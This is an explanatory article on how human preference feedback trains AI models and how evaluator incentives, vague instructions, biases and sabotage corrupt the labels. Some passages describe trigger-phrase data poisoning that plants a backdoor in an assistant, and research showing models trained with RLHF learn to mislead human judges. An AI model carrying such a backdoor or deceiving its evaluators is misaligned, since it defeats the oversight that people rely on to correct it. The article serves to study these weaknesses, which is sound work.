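# Poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases in human feedback for AI training

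## How human feedback is collected and used

Developers of AI language models use human judgement to teach qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. People record which of a model's outputs they prefer, and a training procedure adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. It accounts for much of the difference between a raw language model, which continues whatever text it receives, and an assistant that answers questions. The people who judge the outputs, called evaluators, may be paid contractors, crowd workers or ordinary users of a product. They can make honest mistakes, and the training procedure treats mistaken judgements the same as sound ones.

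### One label from start to finish

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the modern version of the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and video games. A backflip is hard to define in terms of a robot's sensors but easy to recognise, so they showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which looked better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

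For language models, evaluators compare written replies instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another says that the stress is normal and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. Neither is incorrect. If an evaluator sees the two side by side and picks the second, the record of that choice (the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply) is a preference label.

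*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered labels for an early assistant. Crowd workers wrote their own messages to the model, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from that reply. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a reply rated far better counted the same as one rated somewhat better.

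A single label carries very little information, but tens of thousands are enough to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for any prompt and reply. Fitting adjusts the model until the replies that evaluators chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The model can then score replies that no human has read.

That ability makes the last step practical. The language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The reward model only approximates the evaluators' judgments, and with enough optimization a language model will produce replies that score well but that no evaluator would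 like.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from May 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, making each chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. It is simpler, but it doesn't protect against bad labels, because it uses the same labels and relies on the same assumption about how choices relate to quality.

### What the arithmetic does with errors

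The assumption in question is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that connects scores to choices. If reply A has the score $r_A$ and reply B the score $r_B$, the probability that an evaluator picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored output's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

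Training uses the formula in reverse. Developers can't observe scores; they observe choices, and look for the scores that make those choices most likely. If evaluators pick A 73% of the time, the best estimate of the gap is 1. (Real datasets seldom hold many labels on the same pair. The reward model has to pool pairs that resemble each other, but the logic is the same.)

If A is better by 1 point but one label in five is a coin toss because the evaluator wasn't paying attention, the share of labels in favour of A falls from 73% to about 68% (0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 50%). A developer would infer a gap of about 0.78 points from that share, which is too small, but A still comes out ahead, and would even if half the labels were coin tosses. This error is random, so it favours no kind of reply, and its effect on the ranking fades as more labels are collected. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it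 in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

Random error makes a terrible reply and a mediocre one look closer in quality than they are. If one label in five is chosen at random, no reply can be expected to win more than 90% of its comparisons, so even an enormous difference in quality looks like a gap of at most 2.2 in log-odds. The replies still rank in the right order, though, and a developer who knows what share of the labels is random can correct for the error.

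Systematic error, by contrast, can reverse the inferred order of two responses. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, mentions that an evaluator may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful. Suppose response A is 1 point better than response B but shorter, and every evaluator unwittingly adds 1.5 points to the longer one. A's apparent lead is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so evaluators pick A only 38% of the time and B is wrongly ranked higher.

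Collecting more labels makes this worse. With 11 independent labels on the pair, A would still get the majority by chance about one time in five. With 101 labels, that chance falls below 1%. The majority is then almost certain to favor the wrong answer, and no one could detect the error from the labels alone.

Checking a reward model's scores against evaluators' choices does not show whether those choices were biased. Bai and colleagues tested whether their scores predicted choices at the rate the formula implies, and the fit was very good for a model trained only on helpfulness labels. But a reward model fitted to people who overrate length could pass the same test perfectly, because it would accurately predict their preference for longer responses.

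### Who the evaluators are, and how often they agree

The averaging argument works best with many evaluators whose quirks are unrelated. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models and found that most relied on fewer than 100 people. Within these groups, a few people tend to supply most of the data. For Anthropic's assistant, roughly 20 crowd workers supplied about 80% of the data. For a web-browsing question-answerer at OpenAI, Nakano and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, hired 56 contractors, and the top five provided around half the data. If one of those five prefers bullet points, that preference skews the dataset instead of averaging out as it would across a large population.

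It is harder to establish who these people are, because only nine of the 50 papers documented their workforce properly. Kirk and colleagues describe evaluators as overwhelmingly English-speaking, based in the United States and between 25 and 34 years old, but that can't be true of every project. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an OpenAI workforce that was about half Filipino and Bangladeshi, though about half were also aged 25 to 34.

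Professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. A smaller data contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and buyers expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. Some research still uses small pools of annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, relied on 16.

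Evaluators often disagree. The table gives figures from several projects. When the choice is between two replies, two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

| Source of the figure | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | evaluators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% |
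| Nakano and colleagues | evaluators with each other | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | evaluators with researchers | 63% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which evaluators chose the same option out of four as the researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random choice would have matched 25% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

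Even careful evaluators disagree, partly because many pairs of replies are close in quality. For a gap of 1, the formula gives each evaluator a 73% chance of picking the better reply, so two attentive evaluators would agree only 61% of the time. In the summarization project, the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other no more often than the hired evaluators agreed with them. Where the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that discussion could settle much of the disagreement. People also sometimes change their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply 68% of the time.

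Combining several evaluators' answers removes some of the noise. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common answer of three evaluators instead of one evaluator's answer, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the evaluators' errors had been fully independent and the researchers' answers always correct, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The shortfall may reflect errors that the evaluators shared, or simply mistakes in the researchers' answers.

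High agreement between evaluators does not prove that their labels are good. If the bonus for length in the earlier example of two replies were 4 points instead of 1.5, 95% of labels would favour the worse reply, and any two evaluators would agree 91% of the time. Agreement is the usual measure of label quality, and by that measure this dataset would rank as the best.

### What human feedback is for in 2026

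*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how human preference went from driving the whole final phase of training in 2022, through human comparisons, to being one ingredient among several. In 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model made reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks central. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merging them into one model.

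A program can reward a model by checking its mathematical answer against a known solution, or by running its code to see whether it passes tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that such rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, while reward models fitted to preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. Even in mathematics, a checker measures only correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also care about style or length, and correctness doesn't determine how much weight those deserve.

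Rubrics, which are written scoring criteria for a particular prompt, fall between the two. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the criteria might be that the reply names exactly five objects, that each comes from a different culture, and that the reply creates a sense of intrigue. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of the human evaluator, then scores each reply against these criteria.

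Developers still rely on human preferences for questions without a right answer. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the examples of choosing between two poems or two tones of voice. Companies also pay for human comparisons of finished models. Arena, which runs a public site where users vote between anonymous replies, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026 by selling such tests.

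A newer use of human feedback is to build or steer automatic graders. The 16 annotators mentioned above compared pairs of research reports, and their choices were used to train a system that writes rubrics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a platform where people first score each search answer for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then rank the answers side by side, to align the automatic judges with expert preferences. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), either an LLM judge reads the human annotations on a prompt before scoring new replies to it, or a reward model learns from the annotations in advance. At least half of its training prompts had no more than two annotators. A machine may therefore give most of the scores based on a fairly small set of human judgements. As Lambert acknowledges, people outside the companies don't know how much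 of the preference data behind the latest commercial models comes from humans.

### Three ways for honest feedback to go wrong

Poor incentives are the most familiar failure. Evaluators paid a fixed amount per comparison earn more by skimming, and Casper and colleagues note that payment per example is common. Evaluators who skim introduce random errors if they guess and systematic errors if they use a shortcut, such as picking the longer reply.

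Instructions are incomplete when two careful people can both follow them and still give opposite labels. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements from 70 full-time workers, reports that its initial criteria did not specify how correct a reply had to be to count as harmless. Agreement in its quality checks rose by about 15% after the criteria were revised.

Cognitive biases are regular departures from what the evaluator would endorse on reflection. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. They may have preferred these replies because links made them look well sourced, which would be a bias. They may also have skipped checking the links because clicking takes time and most of the project's data came from a platform that paid by the task. The label alone isn't enough to tell whether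 bias or poor incentives produced it.

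## What separates ordinary evaluator error from sabotage

In 2023, Google had contractors judge whether its chatbot Bard gave helpful and accurate dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Their guidelines told them not to bother with a rigorous fact check, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg.

One of these contractors might compare two replies about the dose, one short and correct, the other longer, more confident in tone and recommending a dangerous amount. If she picks the dangerous reply, she may have been careless or out of her depth, or she may want Bard to hurt somebody. The preference label is the same in every case, so telling them apart requires asking what would have led her to pick the correct reply.

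### Evaluators who work against the task

A saboteur understands which reply the developer wants and deliberately picks the other. One way to distinguish her from a careless evaluator is to ask what each would do if the right answer took no effort to find. Suppose two replies recommend different doses of a drug, and a note on the screen gives the correct dose. The careless evaluator would then pick the correct reply, but the saboteur would still pick the wrong one. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, similarly distinguishes noisy feedback from adversarial feedback, in which a person intentionally inverts their preferences or tries to mislead the model in some systematic way.

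Data poisoning is the cruder kind of sabotage. Casper and colleagues describe an evaluator who prefers harmful replies whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. If she labels everything else normally, the reward model learns to give harmful replies high scores only after that phrase, and the finished assistant behaves well until someone types it. Anthropic's early project was open to this attack because its crowd workers could discuss anything with the model, so they could have written the trigger themselves. In 2023, Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were, though similar ones had worked with very few examples on instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample answers instead of comparisons.

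An evaluator may also want a good model, but one that suits her better than it suits everyone else. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this strategic misreporting. Suppose five evaluators are settling how long replies should be, and the developer will use the average of their answers. Four want 100 words and the fifth wants 200, so honest answers give 120. If the fifth claims to want 600, the average becomes exactly 200. (Real evaluators choose between replies and don't name a number, but she could get a similar effect by always picking the longer one, even when it is too long for her own taste.)

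A training method is strategyproof if no evaluator can get a model she likes better by labelling according to false preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. They also prove that, with k evaluators, any strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the benefit that the best model would have given the group. The proof relies on a classic result about elections, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the form they use, it shows that a voting rule nobody can game must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options, both of which serve a group badly.

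### Ordinary failures, sorted by what would correct them

If the contractor means well and could have looked up the dose in two minutes, but earns the same without looking, the incentives are at fault. She would pick A if she were paid for those two minutes or if someone checked some of her work.

If she noticed the wrong dose but assumed that someone else checks the facts, and so took "more helpful" to mean the fuller explanation, the instructions are incomplete. A clearer question corrects the label. Paying her more doesn't, and neither does a self-consistency check, in which she labels the same pair twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent. That paper, too, sorts responses by where the fault arises and what would fix it.

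She may instead be willing, know that accuracy comes first and have the correct dose in front of her, but still find B more convincing because of its confident wording. This is a cognitive bias, and she would pick A if both doses were presented in equally plain wording.

None of these remedies helps an evaluator who cannot tell which dose is right. Whether an evaluator can tell depends partly on the time and tools available. A pharmacist with a reference book could judge this pair correctly, but people fail at some tasks even with plenty of both. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

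Training can make evaluator error worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged a model's answers without knowing whether they came from before or after RLHF. They approved more of the answers from after RLHF, although these were no more often correct, and their error rate rose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link" as outputs grow longer and more complex. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research itself includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI agents doing that research could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending sabotage.

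Sometimes an evaluator misjudges a behavior only because she can't see enough. Casper and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that people were training to grasp an object, using flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. This is an inability that the developer can remove, not a bias, because a second camera angle adds information rather than presenting the same information differently.

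### Cases that are hard to sort

A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's verdict is deceiving her employer, but this is a failure of incentives rather than sabotage, because she doesn't care which reply wins and would give the right label if doing so took no extra effort. Scale AI, a company that supplies evaluators, seems to have had this problem on a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Futurism reported that internal documents describe contributors submitting gibberish and text generated by GPT models, and that many of them still got paid. The cause is different if the contractor asks the chatbot because she can't judge the replies herself. Either way, the errors may be worse than guesses, which tend to cancel out, because people who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes.

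Politics is harder. Suppose an evaluator marks down every reply that speaks well of a carbon tax, and the guidelines never mention politics. Whether her labels are even wrong depends on what the developer wanted from her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- As an extension of the designers, she should answer as they would, and they can overrule her whenever she doesn't.
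- As a source of evidence, she helps the designers learn something they don't already know, either about the facts or about what the public thinks.
- As an authority, she has a say in how the model behaves because she belongs to a representative sample of the public, whether or not the designers agree with her.

Her verdict on the carbon tax is an error in the first role. In the second, it is useful evidence about public opinion but poor evidence about whether a reply is accurate. In the third, it is a vote, though Coyne doubts that a lone evaluator has any such authority. OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it screened applicants for agreement with the team. Anthropic's team mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so a label that counted as a mistake at OpenAI could count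 as data at Anthropic.

If the developer does want politics left out, telling the evaluator so will show what went wrong. If she then stops considering politics, the instructions were incomplete. If she tries to stop but her labels still lean the same way, she has a bias. If she understands the instruction and ignores it, she is misreporting.

A tired worker who picks the longer reply as a shortcut fits two definitions at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes this shortcut to fatigue or lack of care as well as to difficulty judging the content, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure. Either a shorter shift or replies of equal length might correct her labels, so there is no need to choose a single cause. But if she still prefers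 longer replies when she is rested and paid by the hour, better working conditions won't be enough.

The last case is an evaluator who guesses what the reviewer wants. In Coyne's first role, guessing this is the job. If the developer wanted her independent judgement, guessing spoils the data, because the reviewer's opinion gets counted again under her name. The likely cause is then the checking, since someone whose work depends on matching the reviewer has good reason to guess. Checking fixes carelessness in the lisinopril case, but here it can create a bad incentive.

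### Which failures better methods could fix

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with evaluators into two groups. In the first, "misaligned humans" pursue the wrong goals, innocently or maliciously. In the second, evaluators have the right goals but find good oversight difficult. The paper also classes each problem as tractable, if better methods could address it within RLHF, or fundamental, if a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

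| Problem | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and instructing evaluators is difficult | Tractable | Selection and training can improve |
| Some evaluators hold harmful opinions | Tractable | Selection and training can improve |
| An evaluator may poison the data | Tractable | Selection and quality checks can improve |
| People make simple mistakes | Tractable, but marginal | Working conditions and quality checks can improve |
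| Evaluators don't see everything relevant | Tractable | Developers can show them more |
| Some tasks are too hard to judge | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity is limited |
| Models can mislead evaluators | Fundamental | Human fallibility can't be fully overcome |

Casper and colleagues class five of the seven problems as tractable, including sabotage but not inability. This is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because better working conditions and more checking cost money, and the paper lists the trade-off between cost and quality as a fundamental problem. Its "simple mistakes" category also groups haste, inattention and cognitive bias under one set of remedies. These suit haste better than bias, because a rested and well-paid evaluator can still fall for a confident tone.

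The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, starts from the problem that Casper and colleagues call fundamental. Its *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda, assumes that the model knows more about the task than the people judging it. Its examples of what causes systematic error include limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, but not sabotage by evaluators. AISI treats the whole problem as mechanism design, which means arranging the rules so that imperfect judges still produce a good result. Its proposed experiments include weighting labels by the evaluator's confidence, letting evaluators talk before they decide, and having one copy of a model point out flaws in another copy's argument.

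The two framings are compatible, because Casper and colleagues say that solving the problem of hard tasks would mean no longer using human feedback the way RLHF does, and AISI is looking for other ways to use it. But AISI also assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. This assumption holds for an answer about a dose of lisinopril but is doubtful for one about the carbon tax. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, several of them from AISI, lists "plural and contested values" as a separate bottleneck from biased judgement and from limited expertise.

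### How common sabotage is, and how much harm it does

Ordinary failures seem very likely to be far more common than sabotage, though nobody appears to have measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset, with the added option of calling both replies good or both bad. The majority contradicted the original label on 25% of the pairs and judged both replies bad on another 25%.

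Yeh and colleagues then looked for the causes of unreliable labels and found six, none of them sabotage. Where the three relabellers disagreed with one another, the main causes were different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that were largely a matter of taste (28%). Outright mistakes made up only 2%, but this figure does not measure carelessness, because the relabellers would tend to agree about a clear mistake.

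The method can't reveal intent, though, because a saboteur's label would look like a mistake. A careful saboteur would also produce very few bad labels. If one label in a thousand were poisoned, a random sample of 160 would contain no poisoned labels about 85% of the time.

A better argument for the claim is about motive. Anyone paid per comparison gains by hurrying, whereas a saboteur needs a reason to care how the model turns out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes evaluators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels. Many contractors presumably neither know this nor expect to use the model. The argument is weaker for ordinary users, who have a stake in the product. Casper and colleagues warn that cost pressure pushes companies towards collecting free feedback from these users.

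Even if sabotage is rare, it may do a lot of damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with one existing method, a single strategic evaluator can leave the group with a nearly worthless model when a good one was available, by overstating her preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This is a mathematical worst case with simplified preferences, and no one has shown it happening in a commercial dataset. But a lone saboteur is more worrying when a few people do most of the labelling. About 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of about 4% each, while the attacks on instruction tuning needed only a handful of examples.

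Honest errors can also do more harm than their frequency suggests. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, considers debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but systems trained to win could steer the argument towards that 1%. The post therefore suggests planning as though an opponent had chosen where the errors fall. In its version of debate, the system attacking a claim may change a small fixed share of the human answers, and the system defending the claim can win only if its argument still holds after those changes.

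The share is hard to set because it depends on which population of questions is used, and the questions people ordinarily face may be very different from those trained debaters produce. When a reader asked how anyone could verify the figure without an answer key, the reply was that in some cases teams with more time and expertise could produce more accurate answers for comparison.

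## How pay and time pressure reduce effort

Reading two replies carefully takes time, but the developer sees only which one the evaluator picked, so a label that took ten minutes of checking looks the same as one that took ten seconds. Economists call this moral hazard, because the evaluator has to make the effort while the developer benefits from it but can't observe it. How hard she tries then depends on how she is paid, how much time she is given, what could get her removed and who grades her work.

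Most of the evidence comes from workers' own accounts. The most detailed study is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity surveyed 160 US workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, and their survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists helping organisations to "build worker power" among its aims. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages describe only the respondents. Some respondents moderate content or rate search results rather than comparing chatbot replies.

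### Payment per task

Suppose a job pays $1.25 per comparison, whether or not the evaluator's judgment is right. An evaluator who spends five minutes on each comparison earns $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey. Her hourly pay rises to $30 if she takes half as long, and falls to $7.50 if she spends another five minutes on each comparison looking up a fact.

Hurrying does little harm on easy pairs, where the better reply is obvious. It does the most harm on long or technical pairs, where a quick reader won't find the mistake. These pairs also take the longest to check carefully, so an annotator paid per pair loses the most money by taking care over them. Piece rates could therefore produce labels that look fine on average but are poor on the hard pairs. A spot check made up mostly of easy pairs would miss the problem.

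Unpaid time strengthens the incentive to work fast. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Someone who waits an hour for every four she works has to work 25% faster to earn as much as she would by working all five. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the good jobs go quickly, so a worker who reads slowly may also miss the next one. Only 22 respondents had worked out their hourly earnings including waiting time, and 73% of them believed they had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

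Hourly pay removes this reason to hurry, but employers then worry that people will take too long, so they usually set a time limit.

### Task timers

In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Projects differ in what happens when the time runs out, and this affects what a sensible person would do.

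Some evaluators are paid for a fixed number of minutes per task, even if the task takes longer. A worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was unpaid for the last five. Under this rule an evaluator has no reason to finish early, but she has a good reason to stop at the limit, even if she hasn't read everything. If she is comparing two long replies, she may run out of paid time before she finds an error.

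Some tasks pay nothing if the worker doesn't submit them before time runs out. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described one-hour tasks with this rule. An evaluator who is still unsure after 58 minutes can submit a guess and collect the hour's pay, or keep checking and risk getting nothing. On another project, the same worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and was paid only for succeeding. This gives workers a reason to report doubtful cases of misbehavior as real ones, though the former worker didn't say that anyone had done so.

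Pressure can also come from comparison with colleagues. One contractor on Google projects said that people couldn't tell whether they were average or ahead of everyone else, so some pushed themselves until they burned out. If a time limit is based on how long people actually take, those who hurry also shorten the limit for everyone else. Another contractor recalled a manager telling a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project. That pressure came from competition between vendors, which individual evaluators couldn't control.

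Contractors auditing answers for Google's chatbot had deadlines as short as three minutes, on subjects from medication doses to state laws, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. At $14 an hour, the lowest rate that Popular Science gives for Google's contractors in 2023, a worker earns 70 cents in three minutes.

More than 60% of evaluators said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them up the chain because they lacked time. Skipping is honest, but it leaves the hard cases to whoever is willing to rush them. Google narrowed this option in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. It had encouraged raters to skip specialised material that they lacked the expertise to judge, but it began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood.

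### The threat of losing access to work

Vendors often use automated systems to flag and suspend people who miss their targets. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended, nearly always without pay. The threat of suspension should make evaluators more careful if they believe that accuracy protects them, but only 14% said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Workers who know how long they have for a task, but not how their accuracy is scored, will put meeting the time limit first.

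Platforms' secrecy about suspensions is partly deliberate. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that platforms withhold the reasons to avoid helping scammers. But this also prevents honest workers from learning from a suspension. One Outlier worker lost three months of work before a manager reversed a suspension, and concluded that an automatic flag was the only cause.

Layoffs can further weaken the incentive to work carefully. The Nation (2025) reported starting pay of $16 an hour for generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, and $20 or more for "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees. The company had about 1,400 raters on Google's contract, and The Nation reported that hundreds of workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. One worker with a PhD told the union's interviewers that good and bad performers alike were "randomly let go". If workers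 see layoffs as random, the threat of losing their jobs gives them no reason to work carefully.

Better pay gives workers more to lose. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, coders and other specialists who train models for $150 an hour or more but are easily replaced. Whether high pay leads to careful labels depends on the chance that someone notices careless ones. Vendors can monitor workers more closely, and a report covered in Ciraolo's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) accuses Outlier of tracking its workers as well as underpaying them. But tracking software can record that a worker spent ten minutes on a page without showing whether they read it.

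### Scoring by agreement with a reviewer

Vendors commonly have one worker mark another's answers. To score well, an evaluator then has to predict which reply the reviewer would choose, which may not be the better one. Suppose she is 70% sure that the shorter of two replies is better, but has noticed that her reviewer picks the longer one 80% of the time. If she chooses the shorter reply, she has only a 20% chance of matching him, so she has an incentive to choose the reply she thinks is probably worse.

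She saves no effort by conforming, and may even spend longer on the pair. A longer time limit or an hourly wage would therefore not change her answer, though either might help someone who was only rushing.

The former Outlier worker, who had a background in business, said that a reviewer without one marked down a response the worker considered right. The worker could appeal, but managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average instead. So the easiest responses to an unfair mark were to work faster or to agree with the reviewer next time.

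Some accuracy targets seem to leave little room for honest disagreement. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having to be 97% accurate. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The Texas worker's tasks may have had clearer answers, but when comparing summaries like those, nobody could match a colleague 97% of the time without learning that colleague's habits. Doing so would raise agreement without improving the labels.

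Scoring people this way can make sense when the reviewer understands what the developer wants and the evaluator doesn't yet, because learning to match the reviewer is then a form of training.

### Handing the task to a chatbot

A chatbot lets an evaluator meet a time limit without reading anything. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a story for the news site 404 Media, that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using one. Cox interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, projects could involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three contractors said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it, saying they "just needed a little boost", and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with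 the "authenticity" of their work. None of these sources gave a count, so the story shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

The documents forbid both contractors and the reviewers who check their work to use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers may not run detection software, which one document describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for an overall pattern of repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and they must not tell a suspect what raised the suspicion. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

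Of those warning signs, wording and punctuation appear only in written work. If an evaluator chooses between two replies without having to explain her choice, the only sign left is speed, which she can hide by waiting before she clicks. The ban is therefore more likely to catch people who hand over their written critiques than people who hand over their choices.

Low hourly pay may not be the whole explanation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some ChatGPT assignments, but not what the dismissed contractors earned.

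By contrast, a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random, and sometimes purposely chose the worst output to sabotage the training. This is a single anonymous account.

The best measurements of chatbot use by crowd workers are from 2023 and cover writing tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal. They estimated that each summary took about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who used ChatGPT to finish in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

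Existing detectors did poorly on this task. GPTZero, the one that the OpenAI contractors' document singles out, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The team therefore trained its own classifier on human summaries from an older study and ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier was right 99% of the time on test examples. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written when the threshold was a 50% probability, and 15 (33%) when it was 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from those two thresholds. The statistical uncertainty is wider, from about 20% to 61%, because there were so few summaries.

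The team also recorded keystrokes to check the classifier's results. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. Pasting alone doesn't show that a worker used a chatbot, since some people had copied phrases from the abstract. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared hardly any text with the abstract, the classifier marked 10 as synthetic, which is consistent with workers pasting them from a chatbot.

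In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave a similar task to 168 people on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and estimated that about a third used a language model. To test ways of preventing this, they then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Some people were asked to use their own words, and others were asked directly not to use a chatbot. Some saw the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy the text, and others had copying and pasting disabled. The classifier's estimates of chatbot use were as follows.

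| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut use by nearly half. Politely asking people to write in their own words had almost no effect by itself. Confessions were also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people caught by stricter tests, such as a check for impossibly fast completion, admitted it.

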